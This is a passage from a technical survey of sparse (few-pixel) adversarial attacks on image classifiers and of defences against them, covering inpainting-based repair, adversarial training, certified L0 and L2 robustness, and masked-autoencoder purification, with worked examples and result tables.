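Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, presented attacks of both kinds. Their CornerSearch changes as few pixels as possible and needs only the network's logits. For every pixel of a colour image, it tries the eight colours in which each channel is either 0 or 1, and ranks these single-pixel changes by how far they move the logits towards a wrong class. It then combines random picks from the top 100, favouring the highest-ranked, and adds more pixels until the label changes. On CIFAR-10 it needed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 11 for the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack and 47 for JSMA on the same network.

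Every pixel that CornerSearch changes becomes black, white or one of six fully saturated colours. With α above zero, AEPecker's masking rule flags all of these colours except white, as long as the pixel doesn't touch a large extreme region. It doesn't flag white because it exempts a bright value when the pixel's other two values are also bright. CornerSearch changes fewer pixels than the two attacks in AEPecker's tests, but most of the pixels it changes should be at least as easy to find.

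### Hiding changes in busy regions

Croce and Hein considered such pixels too easy to see, so they also tried limiting the size of each change. A uniform cap lets every value move by at most a fixed amount, such as 0.1. Even small changes can still stand out against a plain background, so they designed a second limit that depends on local texture. For each colour value, they compute the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, do the same vertically, and take the square root of the smaller result. Calling this σ, the attack may set

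new value = (1 + λσ) × old value, with λ between −κ and κ.

Here κ limits the strength of the change and is unrelated to the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter. All three channels share the same λ, so the pixel gets brighter or darker without changing colour much. If the values in the row or the column around a pixel don't vary, σ is zero and the attack can't change that pixel.

Suppose a value is 0.5, its horizontal neighbours are 0.4 and 0.6, and its vertical neighbours are 0.3 and 0.7. The standard deviations are 0.082 and 0.163, and σ is the square root of the smaller, √0.082 = 0.286. With κ = 0.4, the CIFAR-10 setting, the value can change by at most 0.057, which keeps it well inside AEPecker's bounds. At this setting, no value can change by more than about 30%, so only values that start above about 0.54 can end up above β = 0.7.

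The limit makes the attack much weaker. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 88.4% accuracy, CornerSearch without the limit reduced accuracy to 2.2% with only 10 pixels per image. Under the texture limit, with up to 100 pixels per image, accuracy was still 52.4% against CornerSearch and 27.6% against a version of PGD. The appendix to *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* suggests that the PGD version may gain strength by changing neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. If so, the PGD version weakens both of AEPecker's marks.

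Inpainting is also least accurate in busy regions, so even a defender who knew which pixels to repaint might introduce errors larger than the changes being removed.

### What a cap costs the attacker

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, measured how many more pixels an attack needs under a uniform cap on amplitude. GreedyFool first chooses pixels using the gradient and a learned map of where changes are hard to notice. It adjusts all the chosen pixels together and adds more until the label changes. It then tries to restore the chosen pixels one at a time, starting with the least altered, and keeps each restoration that leaves the label wrong.

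The table gives the median number of pixels changed when any wrong label counted as a success. SparseFool is an earlier attack that approximates the decision boundary with a flat surface.

| Largest change to any value, in steps of 255 | CIFAR-10, GreedyFool | CIFAR-10, SparseFool | ImageNet, GreedyFool | ImageNet, SparseFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 255 (no cap) | 4 | 13 | 27 | 80.5 |
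| 100 | 8 | 14 | 41 | 94 |
| 10 | 34 | 128 | 222.5 | 615 |

Even with the tightest of these caps, GreedyFool changed only 3.3% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.25% of an ImageNet photograph.

A simple calculation helps show whether these increases in pixel count are large. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a value is 0.5 away on average from whichever end the attacker chooses. A cap of 100 steps reduces the average available change to 0.32, so the attacker should need about 1.6 times as many equally useful pixels. GreedyFool needed 1.5 times as many on ImageNet and twice as many on CIFAR-10. For a cap of 10 steps, the calculation gives 13 times as many, but GreedyFool needed only about eight times as many. Caps therefore raise the pixel count less steeply than in the earlier linear example, where halving each change raised the count from three pixels to ten.

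One likely reason is that large changes have less effect than the gradient predicts. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured this on a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network. Setting the pixels with the highest predicted effect to the ends of their range lowered the true class's margin by an average of only 0.07, compared with a predicted 0.46.

An attacker can get past AEPecker's mask without the 10-step cap by keeping altered values between the two bounds, for example 0.1 and 0.7. A value that starts in this range is on average 0.3 away from the bound the attacker chooses, close to the 0.32 available under the 100-step cap. By this estimate, evading the mask would take about 1.5 to 2 times as many pixels as an unrestricted attack.

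The cap matters more when the attacker has to produce a particular wrong label, but mainly when the cap is very tight. With 100 pixels on CIFAR-10, GreedyFool produced the chosen label for nearly every image, with no cap or with the 100-step cap. The 10-step cap reduced its success rate to 45%.

Dong and colleagues also trained a network to tell adversarial images from normal ones without a repaired copy for comparison. Its accuracy was 94.0% on uncapped GreedyFool images, 67.9% with the 10-step cap and 50.0%, no better than guessing, with a 2.5-step cap. The 2.5-step cap raised the median number of changed pixels to 1,121, still only 1.3% of the photograph. The drop in accuracy suggests that capped attacks could also weaken AEPecker's detector, which may depend more on recognising bright specks than on the repair.

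### Attacks with a fixed number of pixels

CornerSearch and GreedyFool are minimal-norm attacks, which try to change as few pixels as possible. Many later attacks instead fix the number of pixels, k, that an attacker may change. Researchers then measure robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network labels correctly both before and after the attack. A fixed limit makes networks easier to compare. It also suits adversarial training, which needs examples of a known size.

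Sparse-RS, a 2022 attack by Croce and colleagues, needs no gradients. It starts with k changed pixels, swaps some of them for others chosen at random, and sets each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1 at random. It keeps the swap only if the new image brings the network closer to an error.

Sparse PGD does use gradients. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, write the perturbation as

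δ = p ⊙ m,

where p contains a possible change for every pixel and m is a mask with k ones. Gradient descent can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, so the attack gives each pixel a continuous score and selects the k highest. It updates the scores and the changes together, and draws new random scores if the mask stays the same for three steps. One version updates only the changes at selected pixels. The other also updates changes at unselected pixels, so it explores more widely.

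Zhong and colleagues combined both versions with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 steps, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. When allowed to change 20 pixels, about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, the ensemble reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 93.9% to zero.

σ-zero continues the minimal-norm approach and led Cinà and colleagues' L0 ranking. It replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can reduce. It does less well under a fixed pixel budget. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 5 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a robust accuracy of 26.7% against σ-zero and 5.7% against the ensemble. The comparison puts σ-zero at a disadvantage because the attack minimises the number of changed colour values, while the budget counts pixels.

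An attack with a fixed pixel budget may still leave an image only barely in the wrong class, because Sparse PGD, for example, stops as soon as the label changes. A Themis mask will usually hit at least one of 20 changed pixels, and restoring that pixel may then be enough to bring back the original label.

An attacker can avoid this weakness by continuing the search. Dong and colleagues measured how many more pixels this takes, using the first stage of GreedyFool on an ImageNet network. When they required the wrong class to lead by 6 logits instead of 0, the median number of changed pixels rose from 32 to 97, and the share of images that also fooled a different network, VGG16, rose from 23% to 48%.

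### Gradient-guided Random Search

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), from November 2026, combines the strengths of sparse PGD and Sparse-RS. Sparse PGD follows the gradient even when it is misleading, and Sparse-RS ignores it even when it would help. GRS uses the gradient to propose changes but accepts them only if they work. It repeats these steps:

1. For each unchanged pixel, use the gradient to predict how far the margin would fall if every channel moved to the better end of its range. For each changed pixel, estimate how much it contributes to the attack.
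2. Choose pixels to add and pixels to drop at random, with better candidates more likely.
3. Set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, according to the sign of the gradient.
4. Run the network, and keep the swap only if the loss improves.
5. Until a swap succeeds, don't propose the same pixels again.

GRS chooses each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations from the average. It uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals, so a pixel scoring three standard deviations above average is about twice as likely to be chosen as an average one for addition, and about 20 times as likely for removal. T is larger for additions because the gradient predicts their effects less reliably. On four robustly trained ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.06 to 0.12 for additions, compared with 0.63 to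 0.65 for removals.

Suppose the margin's derivatives for the three values of the pixel (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) from the AEPecker example are −0.2, 0.1 and −0.5. Raising the first and third values and lowering the second should reduce the margin, so GRS sets the pixel to (1, 0, 1). The predicted reduction is 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.38. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, AEPecker's rule would flag all three new values.

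The main tests cover 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight of them, not significantly different in nine and weaker in one. It also needed less than half the ensemble's maximum computation. The table shows robust accuracy in six of the settings, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Network and pixel budget | Sparse PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
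| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 5 pixels | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks, 20 pixels | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD (sAT), 20 pixels | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD (sTRADES), 20 pixels | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training, 50 pixels | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
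| ImageNet, XCiT trained against L∞ attacks, 50 pixels | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

The second row is the one setting in which the ensemble was significantly stronger.

The attack works better when the gradient's sign decides which end of the range each value takes. In an earlier version of GRS, when the ends were chosen at random, the attack failed on 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more images in five CIFAR-10 settings. Spending a quarter of the steps on fine-tuning the values brought no significant improvement, so an attacker with no reason to limit amplitude can use extreme values.

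Most of the changed pixels in a finished GRS image should be at the ends of the range, because early swaps replace up to 80% of them at once. Some may have less extreme values, because the attack gives its starting pixels random values. This is an inference from the algorithm, not a measurement.

An attacker could easily remove the mark by having the same search choose between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of 0 and 1, though the attack would then need to change more pixels. AEPecker's masking rule should therefore still work on the strongest unrestricted attacks, but only as long as the attacker does not try to evade it.

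GRS has no rule that spreads pixels out or groups them together. If it placed 20 pixels at random in a CIFAR-10 image, each would have about a 14% chance of touching another. With 100 pixels, the chance would be 54%. Larger budgets therefore make isolation a weaker sign of altered pixels, even when the attacker doesn't try to form clusters.

### Attacks that form clusters

Group-sparse attacks form clusters deliberately. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, introduced one called ATOS. Their aim was partly to reveal which regions of an image a network relies on. ATOS covers the image with overlapping groups of neighbouring pixels and adds a penalty for each group that contains a change:

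penalty for one group = 1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the group) / 2s²).

The penalty is zero for an untouched group and, when s is small, close to 1 for any group with a noticeable change, however many of its pixels changed.

This produces clusters because adjacent pixels share groups. In a single row where every three consecutive pixels form a group, one changed pixel belongs to three groups and has a penalty of about 3. Two changed pixels far apart have a penalty of 6, but two adjacent ones touch only four groups and have a penalty of 4. For three changed pixels, the penalty is 5 if they are adjacent and 9 if they are scattered.

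ATOS also penalises a smooth approximation of the largest change, which discourages extreme amplitudes without a fixed cap. Heshmati and colleagues report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Group-sparse attacks date back to StrAttack in 2018, and some of those before ATOS capped the size of each change.

AEPecker's mask leaves out large clusters and moderate values, so ATOS could evade it with either. Even if the pre-processor flags some of a cluster's pixels, it fills them in using altered values from the unflagged ones. A small cluster of extreme values would probably be easy to repair, because the pre-processor could mask all of it and use the clean pixels around it.

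### What has been tested against inpainting

JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack appear to be the only few-pixel attacks with published results against AEPecker's inpainting. The Carlini-Wagner results include the adaptive version with restarts. The expected results for CornerSearch, GreedyFool, Sparse-RS, sparse PGD, σ-zero, GRS and ATOS are inferred from how these attacks and the defence work.

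Altered values between the two bounds will probably escape the mask. It is less certain that an image with such values will also be misclassified after the repair, or get past the detector.

Sparse-RS would provide a direct test with little extra work. It uses only the network's outputs, so an attacker could run it on the complete system, including the repair step. AEPecker's repair is deterministic, so the same proposed swap would always give the same result. The attacker would add the detector's distance to the loss and restrict new values to the range between α and β. The discontinuous mask complicates a gradient attack but would not stop this search from running.

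### A 2026 detector and sparse PGD

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a recent detector, *USAD*, on few-pixel attacks. It judges a batch of images rather than a single image, and it doesn't use inpainting. USAD compares the batch with a reference set of clean images using two statistics. The first measures how widely the network's internal features are spread across the batch. The second measures how each image's features vary when USAD adds random noise to the image, which is close to the idea behind Themis. A statistical test then keeps the false positive rate for clean batches at about 5%.

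On CIFAR-10, USAD detected essentially every batch of sparse PGD examples, whether the attack changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per image. But Zhou and colleagues don't describe adapting sparse PGD to evade the detector, so this result applies to an oblivious attacker.

The adaptive test of USAD used a dense L∞ attack that fooled the classifier and reduced USAD's statistic at the same time. USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of ten images and nearly all batches of 20 or more. With the feature-spread statistic alone, the detection rate for batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%. Detection rates could be higher or lower against an adaptive sparse attack.

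The batches in these tests also contained only adversarial images. When 80% of the images in each batch of 50 were clean, USAD detected only 35% of the batches under a dense, non-adaptive attack. An attacker who needs only one image to succeed could hide it among many normal ones, whereas AEPecker examines every image separately.

### Training against sparse attacks

The main alternative to reconstruction is adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to label altered images correctly. Croce and Hein tried this with PGD₀, a version of PGD that keeps only the changes to the k most useful pixels after each step. On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy against 10-pixel CornerSearch attacks from 2.2% to 46.0% but lowered accuracy on normal images from 88.4% to 82.3%.

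The benefit largely disappeared under a stronger test. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks with PGD₀ and attacked them with the full ensemble, allowing it to change 20 pixels. The networks' robust accuracies were 2.4% and 4.5%.

They then trained networks against sparse PGD itself. sAT trains directly on adversarial examples, while sTRADES also penalises differences between the network's predictions for a normal image and its altered copy. Training allowed 120 changed pixels, six times the test budget. When sTRADES was trained with the test budget instead, its robust accuracy was only 34.0%. With the larger budget, robust accuracy against the ensemble was 36.2% for sAT and 61.7% for sTRADES, and accuracy on normal images was 84.5% and 89.8% respectively.

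Later attacks have lowered these numbers a little. On a sample of 2,000 test images, GRS reduced the robust accuracy of sTRADES to 58.0%, compared with 61.3% for the ensemble on the same images. An earlier version of GRS reduced it to 55.3% with more than twice as many steps, and that longer run reduced sAT to 32.1%. These figures reflect only the attacks tried so far, whereas certified L0 defences can prove a minimum level of robustness.

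Gradients are also an unreliable guide for attacking the two networks. sTRADES keeps over 80% robust accuracy against Sparse PGD alone, so a test with only this attack, which was used in training, would overstate its robustness by more than 20 percentage points. Robustness also depends heavily on the pixel budget. In tests with the earlier version of GRS, sAT's robust accuracy fell from 71.2% at 5 pixels to 19.7% at 30.

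Training has produced better results on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an sAT network had 86.2% accuracy on normal images and 61.2% when the attack ensemble changed 200 pixels, about 0.4% of each image. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 0% under the same attack. This comparison used only 500 images.

AEPecker's repair rates of 86% to 96% were measured against attacks that did not take the defence into account, whereas the attacks on sAT and sTRADES had full access to the network they had to fool. AEPecker's higher figures therefore don't show that it is the stronger defence. Adversarial training requires retraining the classifier and generating new adversarial examples throughout, while AEPecker can protect an existing classifier without changing it.

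## Random erasing that gives a guarantee

The repair and detection rates of AEPecker and Themis were measured against particular attacks, and a better attack can lower them. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a classifier's label for a particular image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* notes that attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness and certificates give a lower bound. Random erasing can produce certificates, but only if the defender erases most of the image.

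### Voting over small samples of pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, introduced a defence that randomly keeps k of an image's d pixels, erases the rest and classifies what remains. It repeats this with thousands of random samples and returns the most common class. They trained the network on images with the same number of erased pixels.

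The defence doesn't restore the erased pixels, so the network has to tell an erased pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore store each brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and an erased pixel as (0, 0). Black is then (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). Painting all the erased pixels the same average grey worked almost as well.

Suppose that an attacker changes ρ pixels. If a sample contains none of them, the network receives exactly the same input from the original image and the altered one, so its vote is the same. Only samples that contain a changed pixel can vote differently, and their share is

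Δ = 1 − (d − ρ choose k) / (d choose k).

Changing at most ρ pixels can raise or lower a class's share of the votes by at most Δ. A class with more than ½ + Δ of the votes on the original image therefore keeps its majority after any such change.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, 50 kept and 5 changed, the chance that a sample contains no changed pixel is

(974/1024) × (973/1023) × (972/1022) × (971/1021) × (970/1020) = 0.778.

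Δ is 0.222, so the winning class needs more than 72.2% of the vote. If "ship" gets 80% on the original image, it gets at least 57.8% after any change to five pixels.

The proof doesn't depend on the amplitude or position of the changes, so an attacker gains nothing from avoiding extreme values or forming clusters. Averaging gradients over many samples doesn't help either, because the proof covers every altered image such a search could find.

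The defender can't classify every possible sample, so they have to estimate the vote share. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 samples to find the leading class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share, with 95% confidence. If the classifier labels 7,500 of the 10,000 samples "ship", the lower limit is about 74.3%, which is high enough to certify the prediction against changes to five pixels but not six.

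### Why erasing a tenth of the image proves nothing

Themis keeps 924 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels. Only about 8 masks in a million erase all five changed pixels, so Δ is 0.999992 and even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. Even a single changed pixel survives in 90% of the masks, which is too many for a certificate. This argument can certify a prediction against a change to one pixel only if the defence erases more than half of the image.

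The table shows what the formula allows on CIFAR-10 and what Levine and Feizi measured. Their median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels that at least half of all test images provably withstand, counting misclassified images as failures.

| Pixels kept | Vote needed against 5 changed pixels | Most pixels that a unanimous vote could certify | Accuracy on normal images | Median certificate |
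| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 61.6% | 27 | 68.4% | 6 pixels |
| 50 | 72.2% | 13 | 74.2% | 7 pixels |
| 75 | 81.7% | 9 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| 150 | impossible | 4 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| 924, as in Themis | impossible | 0 | not measured | none |

Keeping more pixels improves the votes but makes each changed pixel more likely to affect them. The same network is 93.0% accurate without the defence, so the defence lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a median certificate of 7 pixels. On MNIST, keeping 45 of 784 pixels gave 96.7% accuracy and a median certificate of 8 pixels. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels and 61.0% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for an unprotected network.

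Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST defence. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, nearly four times the certified 8. The true median is probably between the two, although the attack covered only 275 images.

Themis erases too few pixels for a useful certificate, which requires erasing over 90% of the image. Zuo and Zeng chose 10%, partly because Telea's inpainting method performs very well when less than 15% of the image is missing. The proof still works if the defender inpaints each sample before classifying it, because Telea's method fills gaps using only the remaining pixels. If a mask covers every changed pixel, the original and altered images therefore have identical restored copies.

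They also proposed studying erase-and-restore as an alternative to certified defences against L2 changes. The argument about unchanged samples can't give a guarantee here, because a dense L2 perturbation alters every pixel, so no sample is unchanged. A proof would need something else, such as a limit on how quickly the network's scores can change with the input.

### Larger L0 certificates

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) replace random samples with a fixed division of the image. They assign each pixel to exactly one of many small networks. In their best CIFAR-10 setting, each of 115 networks receives about nine pixels, spaced regularly across the image.

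A changed pixel can affect only one vote. At worst, it moves that vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If "ship" has 71 votes and "truck" has 30, the lead is 41, so "ship" stays ahead by at least one vote after 20 pixels are changed. Adding a run-off in which all the networks vote between the top two classes raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13.

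With the 13-pixel certificate, accuracy on normal images is 62.4%. With fewer networks, the method certifies a median of 10 pixels at 75.0% accuracy. Randomised ablation also certifies a median of 10 pixels under a tighter analysis by Jia and colleagues, but at 64.7% accuracy. The fixed division takes 7 milliseconds per image instead of 5.4 seconds, and its guarantee doesn't depend on a statistical estimate.

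These still appear to be the largest median L0 certificates for CIFAR-10. By comparison, CornerSearch needed to change a median of only 2 pixels to fool an ordinary network. An ensemble of 180 networks also certified 41.6% of images against any 24 changed pixels. The adversarially trained network sAT kept only 34.8% accuracy when GRS changed 20 pixels, although it is much more accurate than the ensemble on normal images. The other adversarially trained network, sTRADES, did better in the same test, but there is no proof that a stronger attack won't reduce its accuracy.

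The classifier in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) describes each class by boxes instead of using voting. Each box specifies an allowed range for every pixel. Changing one pixel alters the number of pixels outside a box's ranges by at most one, so comparing these counts gives a certificate. Pal, Vidal and Sulam tested the method only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

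Another approach leaves the classifier as it is and tries to verify each image exactly. If five pixels can change in an MNIST digit, the verifier must rule out about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower limit on the margin for a whole group of sets. If the limit is positive, the group is safe. Otherwise the program splits the group and tries again, and it passes any remaining cases to an exact solver.

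With a limit of 30 minutes per image, *FocusBranch* verified 641 of 740 cases at five pixels across 11 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The verifier from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, verified 375. The method doesn't change the network, so accuracy on normal images stays the same, but it is still limited to small networks and few pixels. The only CIFAR-10 network tested had 4,852 neurons. Deng and colleagues tried ten images on it at three pixels. They excluded one misclassified image and those with known adversarial examples, then verified four of the remaining five.

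### Gaussian noise for L2 changes

Randomised smoothing handles dense changes by adding noise instead of erasing pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies and returns the majority label. A slightly altered image produces nearly the same range of noisy copies as the original, so the votes can't differ much.

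*Position* (2025) gives the resulting certified radius, the L2 distance within which the majority label can't change, as

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where p₁ is a lower limit on the leading class's share of the vote and p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.32. That is nearly twice the average L2 size of 0.17 that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

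A flat boundary explains the formula. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image is 1.28σ from the boundary, and an attacker must move it at least that far to produce a tie. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for the same vote, no other shape of boundary lets a smaller change produce a tie. A larger σ would increase the radius if the votes stayed the same, but noisier copies are harder to classify.

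### Denoising before classification

Most classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so a defender can remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single function. Salman and colleagues did this with trained denoisers in 2020, and in 2022 Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows their set-up on ImageNet, with a ready-made diffusion model and a classifier that has 88.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

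Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. The denoiser only needs to produce an image that the classifier usually labels correctly, so it doesn't have to separate the attacker's change from the random noise. But larger radii require more noise, which makes the denoiser's mistakes matter more. It may return clean-looking images that differ systematically from the classifier's training images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to cope with these errors. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

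Lipschitz networks are the main alternative to smoothing for L2 certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). These networks limit how fast their scores can change. If moving an image by a distance r can change a margin by at most K · r, an image with margin m keeps its label within a distance of m/K. Computing the certificate takes only one run of the network and involves no randomness.

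In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build such a network from operations that never increase the distance between two images. The table gives their best results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and provably continues to label correctly under any change within the radius.

| Images | L2 radius | Accuracy on normal images | Certified accuracy |
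| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses little accuracy on normal images, but its certificates cover only small perturbations. A radius of 0.14 corresponds to about two thirds of a brightness step per value and is smaller than the average minimal Carlini-Wagner attack. Just over half of the images are certified at a radius of 0.42, which is slightly above the linear model's estimate of 0.38 for beating Themis.

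On ImageNet, LipNeXt loses much more normal accuracy, even with two billion parameters. Denoised smoothing, helped by a stronger pretrained classifier, certified more images at an L2 radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.14. But it needs thousands of noisy copies of each image, and its guarantee is statistical.

### What a robust detector would imply

All of these certificates are for classifiers. Guaranteeing that a detector notices an attack is harder than it might seem, even though the detector doesn't have to recover the right label. Florian Tramèr showed in 2021, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, that any detector robust at a distance ε implies a classifier robust at ε/2, though perhaps one that nobody could run in practice.

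Let x be a normal image with the correct label y. A detector and its classifier are robust at distance ε around x if they accept x and label it y, and if every other image within ε either raises an alarm or gets the label y. Suppose an attacker changes x to x′, which is at most ε/2 away. Tramèr's classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x′ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

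The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any other image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x. Since the detector accepted that image, its label must be y, so the new classifier is right.

The search would usually take far too long, so a practical detector might exist even where a practical classifier doesn't. But the construction needs no further training, so if robust classification is hard because networks fail to learn the right features, robust detection at twice the distance must be hard for the same reason.

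This makes strong detection claims easier to judge. The argument also works for L0 distances. For example, a claim that a detector protects 90% of CIFAR-10 images against every change of up to 40 pixels would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 20 pixels, far above the 58.0% that sTRADES kept under GRS. A flaw in the test would be a more likely explanation than a breakthrough, though the comparison wouldn't refute the claim. Tramèr applied this reasoning to more than a dozen published detectors and found that most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

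The same conversion doesn't work for Themis. Zuo and Zeng report detection rates for particular attacks at particular values of κ, which measures a lead in logits rather than a distance. A 99% detection rate on one attack's examples also doesn't measure how many images have some other adversarial example nearby that Themis would miss.

Their adaptive test comes closer, because they searched for any example that would evade the detector. But Zuo and Zeng set no limit on the size of the changes and don't report how large the successful ones were. To make a claim they could convert using Tramèr's argument, they would have to choose a distance, allow the attacker any change up to it, and count the images for which the whole system never accepts a wrong label. Errors on normal images would count too. The ResNet-32 in their tests mislabels 8% of normal CIFAR-10 images, so with that network the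 robust share could not exceed 92% at any distance, even if Themis caught every attack.

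## 2022 to 2026: restoring images with generative models, and how those defences are attacked

Telea's inpainting method fills a gap by applying a fixed formula to nearby pixels. A generative model learns what pictures usually contain from a large collection of images. It can continue a bird's wing across a gap that Telea's method would blur, but it can also draw a wing where the original had none. Many restoration defences since 2022 use either masked autoencoders, which predict hidden parts of an image, or diffusion models, which add noise and then remove it.

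### Predicting hidden patches

A masked autoencoder divides an image into square patches, hides some of them and predicts their contents from the rest. Let b be a mask with a 1 for each visible value and a 0 for each hidden one, and let R be the network. Training on normal images reduces the reconstruction error

‖(1 − b) ⊙ [x − R(b ⊙ x)]‖₂,

which compares the prediction with the image at the hidden positions only.

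The network fills each hidden patch using attention, which weights every visible patch by its relevance, wherever it is in the image. In an example from *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the hidden patch contained a hole in a piece of tape, and the network gave the most weight to a similar hole and to the patches around the hidden one. With an attacked version of the same photograph, it gave heavy weight to distant patches of a different colour and shape. An attacker can corrupt both the values a masked autoencoder uses to fill a patch and the choice of where they come from. With Telea's method, an attacker can corrupt only the values, because the weights depend only on position.

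A defence can replace the whole image with these predictions. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) shuffles the patches, divides them into groups, predicts each hidden group from the others and joins the results. *REMIX* did much the same with single pixels in 2018. But erasing a patch removes the original detail along with the perturbation.

Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, use the predictions differently. Their system, DRAM, never pastes a predicted patch into the image. It assumes that adversarial images have a larger reconstruction error than normal ones, because the perturbation disturbs the way patches fit together. To detect attacks, it compares the errors with those of normal images using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. To repair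 an image, it searches for a small correction δ that lowers the error:

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(gradient of the error), −ε, ε).

Each step moves every value by α in the direction that lowers the error, and clipping keeps each value's total correction within ε. The published formula has a plus sign, which would raise the error. In effect, DRAM runs PGD for the defender, and it needs no label.

Tsai and colleagues tested DRAM on ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 and attackers who ignored the defence.

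| Attack | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Detection rate at 20% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.8% | 41.8% | 57.4% |
| PGD, L2 size up to 1 | 0.7% | 39.6% | 59.0% |
| PGD, L∞ size up to 8/255 | 0.0% | 21.3% | 91.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.1% | 22.4% | 82.0% |

DRAM repairs the L2 attacks best but detects them worst, probably because their perturbations are so small. A perturbation of L2 size 1, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, changes each pixel value by less than one brightness step. A change that small hardly affects the reconstruction error, which makes it hard to detect, but a small correction can undo it.

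The detector would be hard to use in practice, because it flags one normal image in five. It also caught fewer Carlini-Wagner examples than the noise test from Hu and colleagues' detector, which caught 63.0% at the same false positive rate. Feature squeezing caught 2.2%, but flagging images at random would have caught 20%, so this result is a poor measure of how well feature squeezing can work. Tsai and colleagues don't report how the repair affects accuracy on normal images.

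Tsai and colleagues' adaptive attacker tries to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the reconstruction error low. The more weight the attack gave to the reconstruction error, the less often it fooled the classifier, and they conclude that doing both is difficult. But to defeat the repair, an attacker only needs the repaired image to get the wrong label, even if the reconstruction error is high, and their attack never optimised for that.

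### Adding noise and removing it

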